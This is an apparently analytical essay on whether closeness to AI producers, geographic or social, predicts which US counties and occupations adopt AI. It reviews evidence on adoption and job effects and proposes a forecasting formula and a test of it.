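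Sales also don't show who uses AI. An insurer's specialists could use AI to improve its prices and raise its sales while its claims handlers work as before. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) likewise argues that a firm's economic exposure to AI depends on its position in the network of job moves, but it too studies firms rather than the occupations in them. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers can use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, and that firms can adopt it without their workers using it.

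### Distance from AI research

Geography is a cruder measure of closeness to AI producers, but it covers everyone. *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen, 2024) found 17% lower growth in AI jobs in American commuting areas 125 miles from the nearest AI hotspot. A hotspot is an area with more than 1,000 AI publications or patents, according to *Commuting Areas Far From AI Hotspots Experienced 17 Percent Lower Growth* (2026), a summary by the think tank ITIF.

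Hunt and colleagues found that distance from places that published AI papers mattered, while distance from places with AI patents did not. This suggests that universities and the people they train are important. State borders accounted for a fifth of the effect of distance, possibly because people are less likely to move to another state and take their know-how with them. If AI spread mainly through contact between colleagues, one would expect distance to matter because it makes collaboration harder, but they found no sign of this.

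The study used job advertisements, so it measures the hiring of people with AI skills. It doesn't show whether an accountant far from a hotspot is slower to start using chatbots. Its result fits the work of Kalyani, Bloom and co-authors, who found that high-skill jobs in earlier technologies stayed near the places that pioneered them.

*The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2025) provides the earliest evidence for chatbots. It counted internet searches for ChatGPT by county in the chatbot's first six months. Searches were unusually common in coastal cities and unusually rare in Appalachia, the Midwest and the South. Counties with many searches had more jobs in technology and finance, but education was the strongest predictor. Searches show only that people had heard of ChatGPT, which is the step where living near AI producers would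 be most likely to help.

### College towns ahead of Silicon Valley

Three years later, AI use was highest outside the places where companies build it. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in each American county. The researchers work at Microsoft and used records from its products, which capture use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft's Copilot.

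Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's new AI map shows something surprising*, reports that Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, ranked first with 73.7%. The next four places were also college towns, in Virginia, Idaho, Texas and Iowa. Among states, Texas (35.4%) was slightly ahead of California (34.1%), and both were behind Maryland and Utah. The District of Columbia had 40.6%.

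AI use was 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. It was higher where more people worked in professional services, information, finance or health care, and lower where more worked in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining. These differences remained when Misra and colleagues compared counties with similar resident age, income and urban character. Task exposure would predict most of them, since office work is more exposed than farm work.

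California ranked higher in Anthropic's usage data. According to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption*, California, the District of Columbia and Utah used Claude most relative to their population in August 2025. Part of the reason is probably that Claude is especially popular with programmers, and coding was a major use in California. The measures also differed, since Microsoft counted people who use AI while Anthropic counted how much people used Claude. A few very heavy users would therefore raise California's figure only in Anthropic's data. Living near AI producers may be more closely related to how much people use AI than to how many use it.

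Microsoft's figures may also understate AI use in California. They come mostly from desktop and laptop computers running Microsoft products, and if Californian engineers are more likely to use Apple computers, the records will miss many of them. Misra and colleagues adjusted for access to devices but acknowledge that they couldn't fully remove this kind of bias.

College towns are a poor test of whether closeness to AI producers speeds adoption. Many have computer science departments, but they also have thousands of students who use chatbots for essays. Microsoft's measure doesn't separate work from study or leisure, so a college town can rank first even if its accountants and nurses use AI no more than those elsewhere.

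### Why the county map can't show spread between neighbours

It is tempting to use Microsoft's estimates to test whether AI spreads from one county to the next. They aren't suitable for this, because the method already assumes that neighbouring counties are alike. Many counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable figure of their own, so the model combines several sources of information:

estimate = national level + age and urban character + state + neighbouring counties + noise.

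The estimate is on a transformed scale that keeps the final percentage between 0 and 100. The result for a county with plenty of data, such as Manhattan, depends largely on its own records. The result for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 inhabitants, comes almost entirely from neighbouring counties, its age mix and its rural character.

If AI use rises in a city but doesn't change in the small county next door, the model will still raise its estimate for the county. A researcher who then finds that the two estimates rose together is seeing only the effect of the model's assumption.

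The estimates for college towns have a similar problem, because the share of people aged 18 to 24 is one of the model's inputs. The link between students and AI use is probably real, since the model learned it from counties with good data. But the estimate for a small college town may depend heavily on the model's prediction for places with many young people. For 268 counties with unreliable records, Misra and colleagues replaced the estimate with one calculated from age and state alone.

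In one of their own checks, they left out blocks of adjoining counties in each of the five largest states and predicted AI use there with and without the part of the model that covers neighbours. Including it reduced the error by 10 to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania but didn't help in Texas or New York. Neighbours therefore add a moderate amount of information beyond age, urban character and state in some states and none in others. Even where they help, the reason could be that adjoining counties have similar jobs.

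### Related skills matter more than distance

Programming skills are a better test of distance because researchers can date their arrival in each city. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (Wachs, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grouped topics from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, into 237 skills and located three million users. Thirty-five of the skills were new, including deep learning and cloud computing, and almost two-thirds of these started in London, Silicon Valley, New York or Seattle.

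Wachs and colleagues then estimated how quickly each new skill reached about 975 other cities, using an adoption hazard as in the studies of doctors and engineers. They counted a city as adopting a skill once its programmers used it more than the world average. They compared two predictors, the city's distance from where the skill began and how much the city already specialised in related skills. They measured the second from 0 to 1, where a city at 0.4 specialises in skills that carry 40% of the total weight of all skills related to the new one.

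We can test how well each predictor orders cities by comparing them in pairs and checking how often the one with the higher predicted hazard adopted first. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|
| Distance from the skill's origin | 53.2 |
| Related skills | 69.3 |
| Both | 69.3 |
| Both, plus population and diversity of skills | 70.8 |

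Distance predicted adoption hardly better than chance, and it added no predictive power beyond related skills. For a skill that began in Silicon Valley, being as far away as Bengaluru instead of Seattle lowered the hazard of adoption by at most 13%. A one-standard-deviation difference in related skills between cities changed it by 34 to 74%.

This is good evidence that living near the inventors matters little to programmers, but weaker evidence about whether contact with them matters. Programmers in Bengaluru may have worked with colleagues in California for years, and this measure would still place them 13,800 km away. Everyone in the study also already writes software and can read the same documentation online. An insurance clerk who has never used anything like an AI agent might benefit more from having someone nearby to explain it.

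For occupations, the equivalent of related skills would be experience with similar tools. An occupation that already automates work with scripts and templates could take up agents sooner than one that doesn't, even if neither has contact with AI producers.

### American programmers are losing their lead

If closeness to AI producers gave a permanent advantage, American programmers should stay well ahead of others. In *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 31 million Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) from public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30% of new functions by American contributors, compared with about 24% for German programmers, 23% for French, 22% for Indian, 15% for Russian and 12% for Chinese.

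American programmers had led in adopting AI since the first coding assistants appeared, but Daniotti and colleagues conclude that other large countries are catching up quickly. India started late and had nearly matched France by the end of 2024. The American lead looks temporary, though the data end two years ago, before most of today's coding agents.

Russia and China are harder to interpret because sanctions and regulation may have kept programmers there from using American AI tools, and many Chinese programmers publish their code on a different site. Differences in access could also explain some of the early American lead, without any influence from AI producers on the programmers around them. For workers in general, Bick and colleagues attribute an important part of the gap in AI use between the US and Europe to differences in their workforces and types of firms, and also link AI use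 to management practices.

### Who writes complaints with AI?

Consumer complaints show a very different pattern from early searches for ChatGPT. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 687,241 complaints to an American financial regulator and estimated that about 18% of the text came from AI by August 2024.

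In the third quarter of 2024, AI adoption was 19.9% in areas where fewer people than the state median had a bachelor's degree and 17.4% in more educated areas. This gap was slightly larger within highly urban areas. As usual, adoption was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). California, where many AI companies are based, had 17.4%, close to the national figure, while Arkansas had 29.2% and Missouri 26.9%.

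A simple explanation is that people use AI where it helps them most. Someone who rarely writes formal letters gains more from a chatbot's help with a complaint than a lawyer does. If so, usefulness would matter more than education or closeness to AI producers, at least for a task anyone can do with a free chatbot.

There are other possible explanations. People who complain to a regulator aren't typical of their area, and some complaints may come from businesses that write them for many clients. Liang and colleagues also warn that AI text may have become harder to detect. A private complaint also doesn't show whether its writer uses AI at work. The same study found more AI-assisted text in job advertisements from small firms founded after 2015 (10 to 15% for some roles) than from those founded before 1980 (usually under 5%), so a firm's age may be a better guide to early adoption at work than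 its location.

### How Facebook friendships could settle the question

The Social Connectedness Index, Meta's measure of Facebook friendships between places, is a better measure of whom people know than distance is. If the index is twice as high for one pair of places as for another, two random users, one from each place in the first pair, are twice as likely to be friends. *The Social Connectedness Index* (Johnston, Kuchler and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which uses friendships from January 2026, covers 178 countries and goes down to American ZIP codes.

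Friendships depend only partly on distance. Bailey, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Social Connectedness*, found that American counties 10% farther apart have about 15% fewer friendships between them. Yet people in San Francisco have only 27% of their friends within 50 miles, compared with 57% for people in Kern County, California. San Francisco has many ties to the north-eastern US, while Kern County has strong ties to Oklahoma and Arkansas, probably because families moved from there in the 1930s. Researchers can use these distant ties to separate the effect of knowing people from the effect of living near them.

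A researcher could calculate how much AI use there is among the friends of people in county i:

S_i = Σ_j (SCI_ij × N_j × A_j) / Σ_j (SCI_ij × N_j),

where SCI_ij is the index for counties i and j, N_j is the number of people in county j and A_j is the share who use AI. Multiplying the index by N_j gives a figure proportional to the number of friends that an average person in county i has in county j.

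In a made-up example, two counties are equally far from San Francisco and have similar jobs, ages and education. In the first, 20% of residents' friends outside the county live around San Francisco, where 50% of adults use AI, and the rest live in places where 30% do. S is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34%. In the second, only 5% of those friends live around San Francisco, so S is 31%. If friendships spread AI, use should grow faster in the first county over the following year. The researcher could test closeness to AI producers more directly by replacing S with the share of friends who live where AI companies are based.

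No published study appears to have done this for AI. Researchers have used the index to study trade, the spread of COVID-19, bank lending and investment. Bailey and colleagues found in 2018 that it was correlated with the spread of innovation between places, but they stress that such correlations don't show that friendships were the cause.

The main obstacle is the data on AI use. Microsoft's county estimates would bias the test towards finding an effect, because they are partly based on data from neighbouring counties and most people's friends live nearby. The test would need the raw county records, limited to counties with many users, or a survey large enough to give figures for each county. Microsoft plans to update its map every three months, so its records could show changes over time.

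Timing is less of a problem. The index hardly changes from year to year, and the 2021 and 2026 versions have a correlation of 0.97 across American counties. Researchers could therefore use the 2021 friendships, which can't have resulted from people using ChatGPT.

Homophily would still be a problem, since counties with similar incomes, education and politics have more friendships with each other. A chance event would help separate the effect of friendships from that of similarity, as lost phones did in the study of phone purchases. For example, a large university might give all its students a paid AI service while similar universities don't. If AI use then rose in distant counties where many people have friends near that university, friendships would be a more likely explanation than similar jobs.

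Even a clear result for a county would combine all its occupations. To study occupations, researchers could compare people in the same job, such as accountants in counties whose residents have many friends around San Francisco and accountants in counties whose residents have few. If accountants in the well-connected counties started using AI earlier, closeness to AI producers would help predict adoption even after accounting for their tasks.

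## What should change in forecasts of which jobs AI affects, and when?

Suppose researchers did find that accountants with many friends around San Francisco take up AI sooner. A forecaster still wouldn't know how many accountants will lose work, because that also depends on what their employers do with the time AI saves. It helps to split a labour forecast into three numbers:

loss of labour demand = E × A(t) × d.

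E is the occupation's task exposure and A(t) is its adoption of AI at date t. The effect, d, is the share by which demand for labour on exposed tasks falls where people use AI.

If two occupations both have an exposure of 0.6 and an effect of 10%, but adoption is 70% in one and 25% in the other, the first loses 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 4.2% of its labour demand and the second loses 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.5%. A forecaster who looked only at exposure would expect the same loss in both.

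Evidence about networks changes only the estimate of adoption, A. If technical writers work beside developers, that is a reason to expect more of them to use AI next year, but it doesn't change what AI can do for their tasks or how their employers respond. It may also affect when the loss happens but not how large it is. If the occupation at 25% adoption eventually reaches 70%, it too loses 4.2%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that rise in adoption takes about 4.6 years at the recent speed for all American workers and about two years at the speed for managers.

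The effect is much less certain than adoption. If it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, the occupation at 70% adoption could lose between 0 and 8.4%, and a perfect adoption forecast wouldn't narrow that range.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting adoption twice. Anthropic's observed exposure already reflects how people use Claude, and Dominski and colleagues' scores already allow for barriers to use, so multiplying either by A would make the forecast loss too small. Eloundou's scores don't have this problem.

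### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of change is among young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread job losses. Since November 2022, employment in their sample had grown by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

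Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

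Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but it halves when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. That could mean that graduate jobs had other troubles, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than elsewhere. For 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's data and about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

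Because the researchers measured AI with exposure scores and records of Claude use, they don't know which employers had adopted it. The gap they found therefore combines the adoption rate with the effect of adoption. A 10% effect at 70% adoption produces the same loss as a 20% effect at 35% adoption. If AI caused the whole gap, the effect in the imaginary occupation with 70% adoption would have to be about 45% for young workers and close to zero for experienced workers. Forecasts should estimate the effect separately by age and look at hiring before layoffs.

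Excluding computing occupations leaves this gap essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, so it doesn't depend on the occupations closest to AI producers.

Dominski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for every 12 points its exposure score had risen. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs, and from young people without a degree. Technical occupations, where AI had advanced the most, contributed little.

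This result is a problem for forecasts that rely on how many workers say they use AI. Software developers are among the heaviest users, while customer service representatives use AI much less than their exposure predicts. Yet customer service jobs are the ones young people are no longer getting. As Anthropic's records suggested, employers may be using AI to answer customers directly.

Bonney and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in a Census Bureau survey of American firms. Employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into business functions such as marketing. After the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI was not linked to falling employment. Reported job cuts were rare, at 2%. Still, a forecast of labour demand should include adoption by employers, but producer proximity has mostly been a theory about workers.

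### Two Danish answers

Humlum and Vestergaard came closer to observing adoption and its effect together by comparing Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Through December 2024, they found no difference in total hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

Young people's employment fell in several of the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, but it didn't fall more at the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even if all those workplaces had suffered the largest decline that the data allow, chatbots would explain only about 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young people's share of employment. The researchers suggest that the economy, or firms that froze hiring because they expected AI to take over work, may explain the rest.

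Their near-zero result is weaker evidence against a modest effect than it looks. Many people used chatbots even where employers did nothing, so the study compares adoption of about 76% with about 41%, rather than full adoption with none. With an exposure of 0.6 and an effect of 10%, that 35-point difference would reduce labour demand by 2.1%, about the largest loss the study could have missed. The study rules out a large effect by the end of 2024, but not the one in the imaginary example.

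Economists at Denmark's central bank got a different answer in *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Two years later, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend. The shortfall was mostly among people under 30 and came from reduced hiring, while average wages hardly changed.

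Employment at the adopting firms still grew, and the loss appears only in comparison with a trend. If these firms had expanded unusually fast before 2023, a return to normal growth would look like a loss from AI. But Bonin and colleagues had an extra year of data, and their survey covered AI in general, so they may have picked up changes that came too late for Humlum and Vestergaard or involved other tools. They found no effect on young people's employment in Denmark as a whole and suggest that those affected found work at other firms. A forecast for an adopting firm can therefore be too pessimistic for the occupation as a whole.

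### What job advertisements show

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) covers American job advertisements up to February 2025 and moves out of employment up to late 2025. After ChatGPT's release, occupations whose predicted AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher had 2.7% fewer advertisements than otherwise expected. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the true figure could be zero or a fall of 8%. Moves into unemployment didn't clearly change either.

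Workers expect much worse. On average, they see a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and those who already use it at work see a 25% chance.

When Hartley and colleagues replaced Eloundou's scores with Anthropic's, the fall in advertisements became a statistically significant 11%. They are reluctant to trust this figure, because firms that need to cut costs may also push their staff to use AI. To avoid this problem in their main analysis, they predicted each occupation's adoption from its exposure alone.

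This is a sensible way to estimate an effect, but it gives occupations with the same exposure the same adoption, which removes the differences that producer proximity might explain. The researchers found such differences in their own survey, where managers used AI more than their exposure predicts and office staff used it less.

The analysis would also have missed the effect in the imaginary example. In these data, 10 points more predicted adoption goes with about 0.3 more exposure. At an effect of 10%, an occupation with an exposure of 0.3 and 30% adoption would lose 0.9% of its labour demand, and one with an exposure of 0.6 and 40% adoption would lose 2.4%. The 1.5-point difference is well within the margin of error, even though job advertisements probably react more strongly than employment.

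### The effect can be a gain

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) estimated why older kinds of AI affected occupations differently, by studying what American firms used AI for between 2010 and 2023. An occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to its employer's AI lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's staff over five years. But if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could spend more time on the others, and a one standard deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%.

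Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the loss. The largest losses were in business, finance and engineering occupations, whose share of national employment fell by nearly 2% in five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, even though AI does few of their tasks, because their employers rarely adopt AI and grew more slowly. The three-part formula would predict no loss for these workers.

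Growing firms may buy more AI anyway, so Hampole and colleagues got these results by looking at which universities each firm had long recruited from. Firms with ties to universities that later produced many AI graduates could hire AI specialists more easily, and they adopted more AI. Their employment then grew. So closeness to AI specialists can raise adoption without reducing employment at the firm, at least for this earlier technology.

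The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects very different outcomes for occupations with similar AI exposure, ranging from a decline of about 40% to growth of about 40% between 2024 and 2034. Song, Brand and colleagues found this in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* by comparing the projections with Eloundou's exposure scores. Among highly exposed occupations, the Bureau expects growth for statisticians and information security analysts, and decline for telephone operators and typists. The projections reflect much besides AI, but they suggest that job losses shouldn't be predicted from exposure alone.

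### When closeness to AI producers should help

Producer proximity should improve a forecast most when a tool is new and workers can choose whether to use it. Few people know yet what the tool is good for, but a technical writer, for example, can ask a developer who has already tried it. In the earlier hazard model, the occupation with close ties to developers had a lead that shrank from 16 points to 2. With an exposure of 0.6 and an effect of 10%, those leads correspond to differences of about 1% and 0.1% in labour demand.

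When a tool is near saturation, a forecaster learns more from an occupation's current adoption and likely ceiling than from its social ties. But each tool saturates separately, so ties could matter again for AI agents.

Company-wide rollouts also weaken the link between workers' social ties and when they start using AI. If a bank gives 20,000 clerks an AI assistant on the same day, nothing about the clerks' acquaintances predicts the date. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 61% of the Danish employers who encouraged chatbots also provided a company version. For such tools, forecasters should look for employers that have ties to suppliers or have their own engineers, and then find out which occupations those employers have chosen.

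Licensing rules can limit either AI adoption or its effect on jobs. A rule against entering clients' data into a chatbot keeps adoption low, even among advisers who know many developers. A rule that a licensed person must sign the final document lets adoption rise but protects much of the demand for that person. Only about 6% of the Danish employers banned chatbots outright, mostly in work that involves sensitive data or requires accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

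Licences also block one way AI changes who does a job. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support, but found no such link in licensed occupations such as teaching and accounting. Forecasters who want to know when AI will change licensed work should watch for the date the licensing rules change.

### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

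AI can also affect an occupation whose members don't use it. In November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people don't yet understand. It also reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years rushed to release an unfinished manuscript.

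In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models could produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human intervention. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, reports that some mathematicians, known as "AI vegans", refuse to use AI. Their adoption is zero, so the formula predicts no loss for them. But someone else can still use AI to solve a problem they have spent years on, and their published theorems may count for less when they apply for jobs.

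Forecasts therefore need a fourth number for work that AI does without the occupation using it, whether an employer, a customer or an AI company runs the system:

loss of labour demand = E × A(t) × d + s.

If s is 5%, the imaginary occupation with 25% adoption loses 6.5% instead of 1.5%, and the one with 70% loses 9.2% instead of 4.2%. Network data on workers provide no information about s. The customer service jobs may belong here too.

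Early-career mathematicians felt the pressure before the Riemann proof. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than half of those who used AI for research disliked using it, but more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month.

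DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind. If that is right, people adopted AI because it had already changed their prospects, which reverses the usual order. The respondents chose to take part, so worried people may be over-represented, and their intentions to leave don't show that jobs were lost.

Closeness to AI producers may still help explain why AI reached mathematics early. AI companies employ mathematicians, and a computer can check a proof much as it can run a program. Closeness would then matter because it affects what producers choose to build, not because mathematicians copy the developers they know.

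Etingof and Gerovitch expect the mathematics profession to change rather than disappear. They want departments to judge candidates by talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers, because someone still has to understand and explain what AI finds. Their reasoning is plausible for teaching and exposition, but it doesn't show that universities will pay for as many mathematicians as before.

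### Are other professions more cushioned than software?

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that forecasters should worry less about other professions. Software engineering has very capable AI, fast adoption and few regulatory barriers. If AI hasn't caused mass layoffs there, they think most other professions should be even better protected.

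They describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, executing it and delivering a result that someone can answer for. AI has mainly reduced the work of execution. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build and check that it worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that companies often blame AI for layoffs with other causes. In New York, employers can tick a box for AI when they announce mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey they cite, 21% of executives had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they had put in place. The survey fits Humlum and Vestergaard's suggestion that firms may stop hiring young people before they adopt AI. Some job losses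 will therefore come earlier than any adoption curve predicts.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, however, that layoffs are a poor measure of the effect. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists in which the number of software engineers kept growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. If 94% of the tasks are exposed, as Anthropic estimated for computing occupations, and 79% of developers use AI, the effect would be about 12%. So the 10% in the imaginary example is plausible, although the Federal Reserve estimate leaves out people who became self-employed.

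Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people buy far more software when it gets cheaper, which creates work for engineers. Many occupations lack this protection. For example, an insurer that processes claims more cheaply doesn't receive many more of them. Its clerks also have less to decide, because the insurer has written the rules for them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that jobs for programmers, who mostly carry out others' decisions, have been shrinking for a long time, unlike jobs for software engineers. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers have more in common with the programmers.

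The employment data support this reply. The decline that Dominski and colleagues found among young workers came mainly from office and customer service jobs, which also have few regulatory barriers. Mathematics is a harder case because computers can check proofs, so AI has taken over some of the delivery as well, but people still have to make sense of the 17 million lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right for doctors and lawyers, who make difficult decisions and answer for them under a licence, but it doesn't justify forecasting a smaller effect for every occupation outside software. Forecasters could instead ask how much of an occupation's paid time is spent making decisions and taking responsibility for them, and whether customers would buy more if its work became cheaper.

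### How to test whether closeness improves the forecast

A fair test would use only what a forecaster could have known in 2024 to predict each occupation's adoption in 2026.

1. Take adoption by occupation in both years from the same survey.
2. Measure task exposure with Eloundou's 2023 ratings, which predate the adoption data.
3. Measure producer proximity with older staff records, for example as the share of an occupation's members who worked in 2021 at firms where at least a tenth of the staff were software developers.
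4. Fit the forecasts to 2024 adoption, add the same national growth to all of them, and compare the results with 2026.

The equation to fit is

log[A_i / (1 − A_i)] = α + βE_i + γP_i,

where A_i is adoption in occupation i in 2024, E_i is its exposure and P_i its producer proximity. The logarithm keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. Setting γ to zero gives the forecast from exposure alone, and setting β to zero gives the one from proximity alone. Estimating both gives the combined forecast.

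All three should be tested against a simple forecast that adds national growth to each occupation's last known adoption. At the recent US pace, an occupation at 25% in 2024 would be at about 44% in 2026, and one at 70% would be at about 84%. A one-year version of the test would start from last year's adoption. If the simple forecast does best, proximity may still explain why some occupations are ahead, but a forecaster with survey data doesn't need it.

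Two error measures answer different questions. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and actual adoption, in percentage points. The concordance index is the share of pairs in the right order, as in the study of programming skills. Here is a made-up example:

| Occupation | Actual adoption (%) | Forecast 1 (%) | Forecast 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 65 | 45 | 50 |
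| Paralegals | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| Nurses | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Bank tellers | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 16.25 | 10 |
| Concordance index | | 100% | 83% |

Forecast 1 would be better for deciding whom to train next, and Forecast 2 for estimating how many people to train. For questions about dates, researchers could also report the average error, in months, in predicting when an occupation passes 50% adoption.

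Small survey samples would make every forecast look less accurate than it is. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 people in six waves, or about 50 per wave for each of their 85 occupation groups. If true adoption is 40%, even a perfect forecast would miss the survey figure by about 5.5 percentage points on average. The forecast from last known adoption would be affected most, because its starting point contains the same kind of error. Combining several waves for each year would reduce this error.

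Researchers should also repeat the test without computing occupations, which are both highly exposed and close to AI producers. If proximity improves the forecast only when these occupations are included, it may only indicate which jobs are in computing. A separate test for agents would show whether proximity matters more for newer tools.

Fitting adoption in a single year shows which occupations are ahead, but not which are speeding up. A stricter test would fit the change from 2024 to 2025 and predict the change from 2025 to 2026. But researchers already know much of what happened by 2026 and could unintentionally choose the measure of proximity that works best. They could avoid this by publishing their forecasts for 2028 now.
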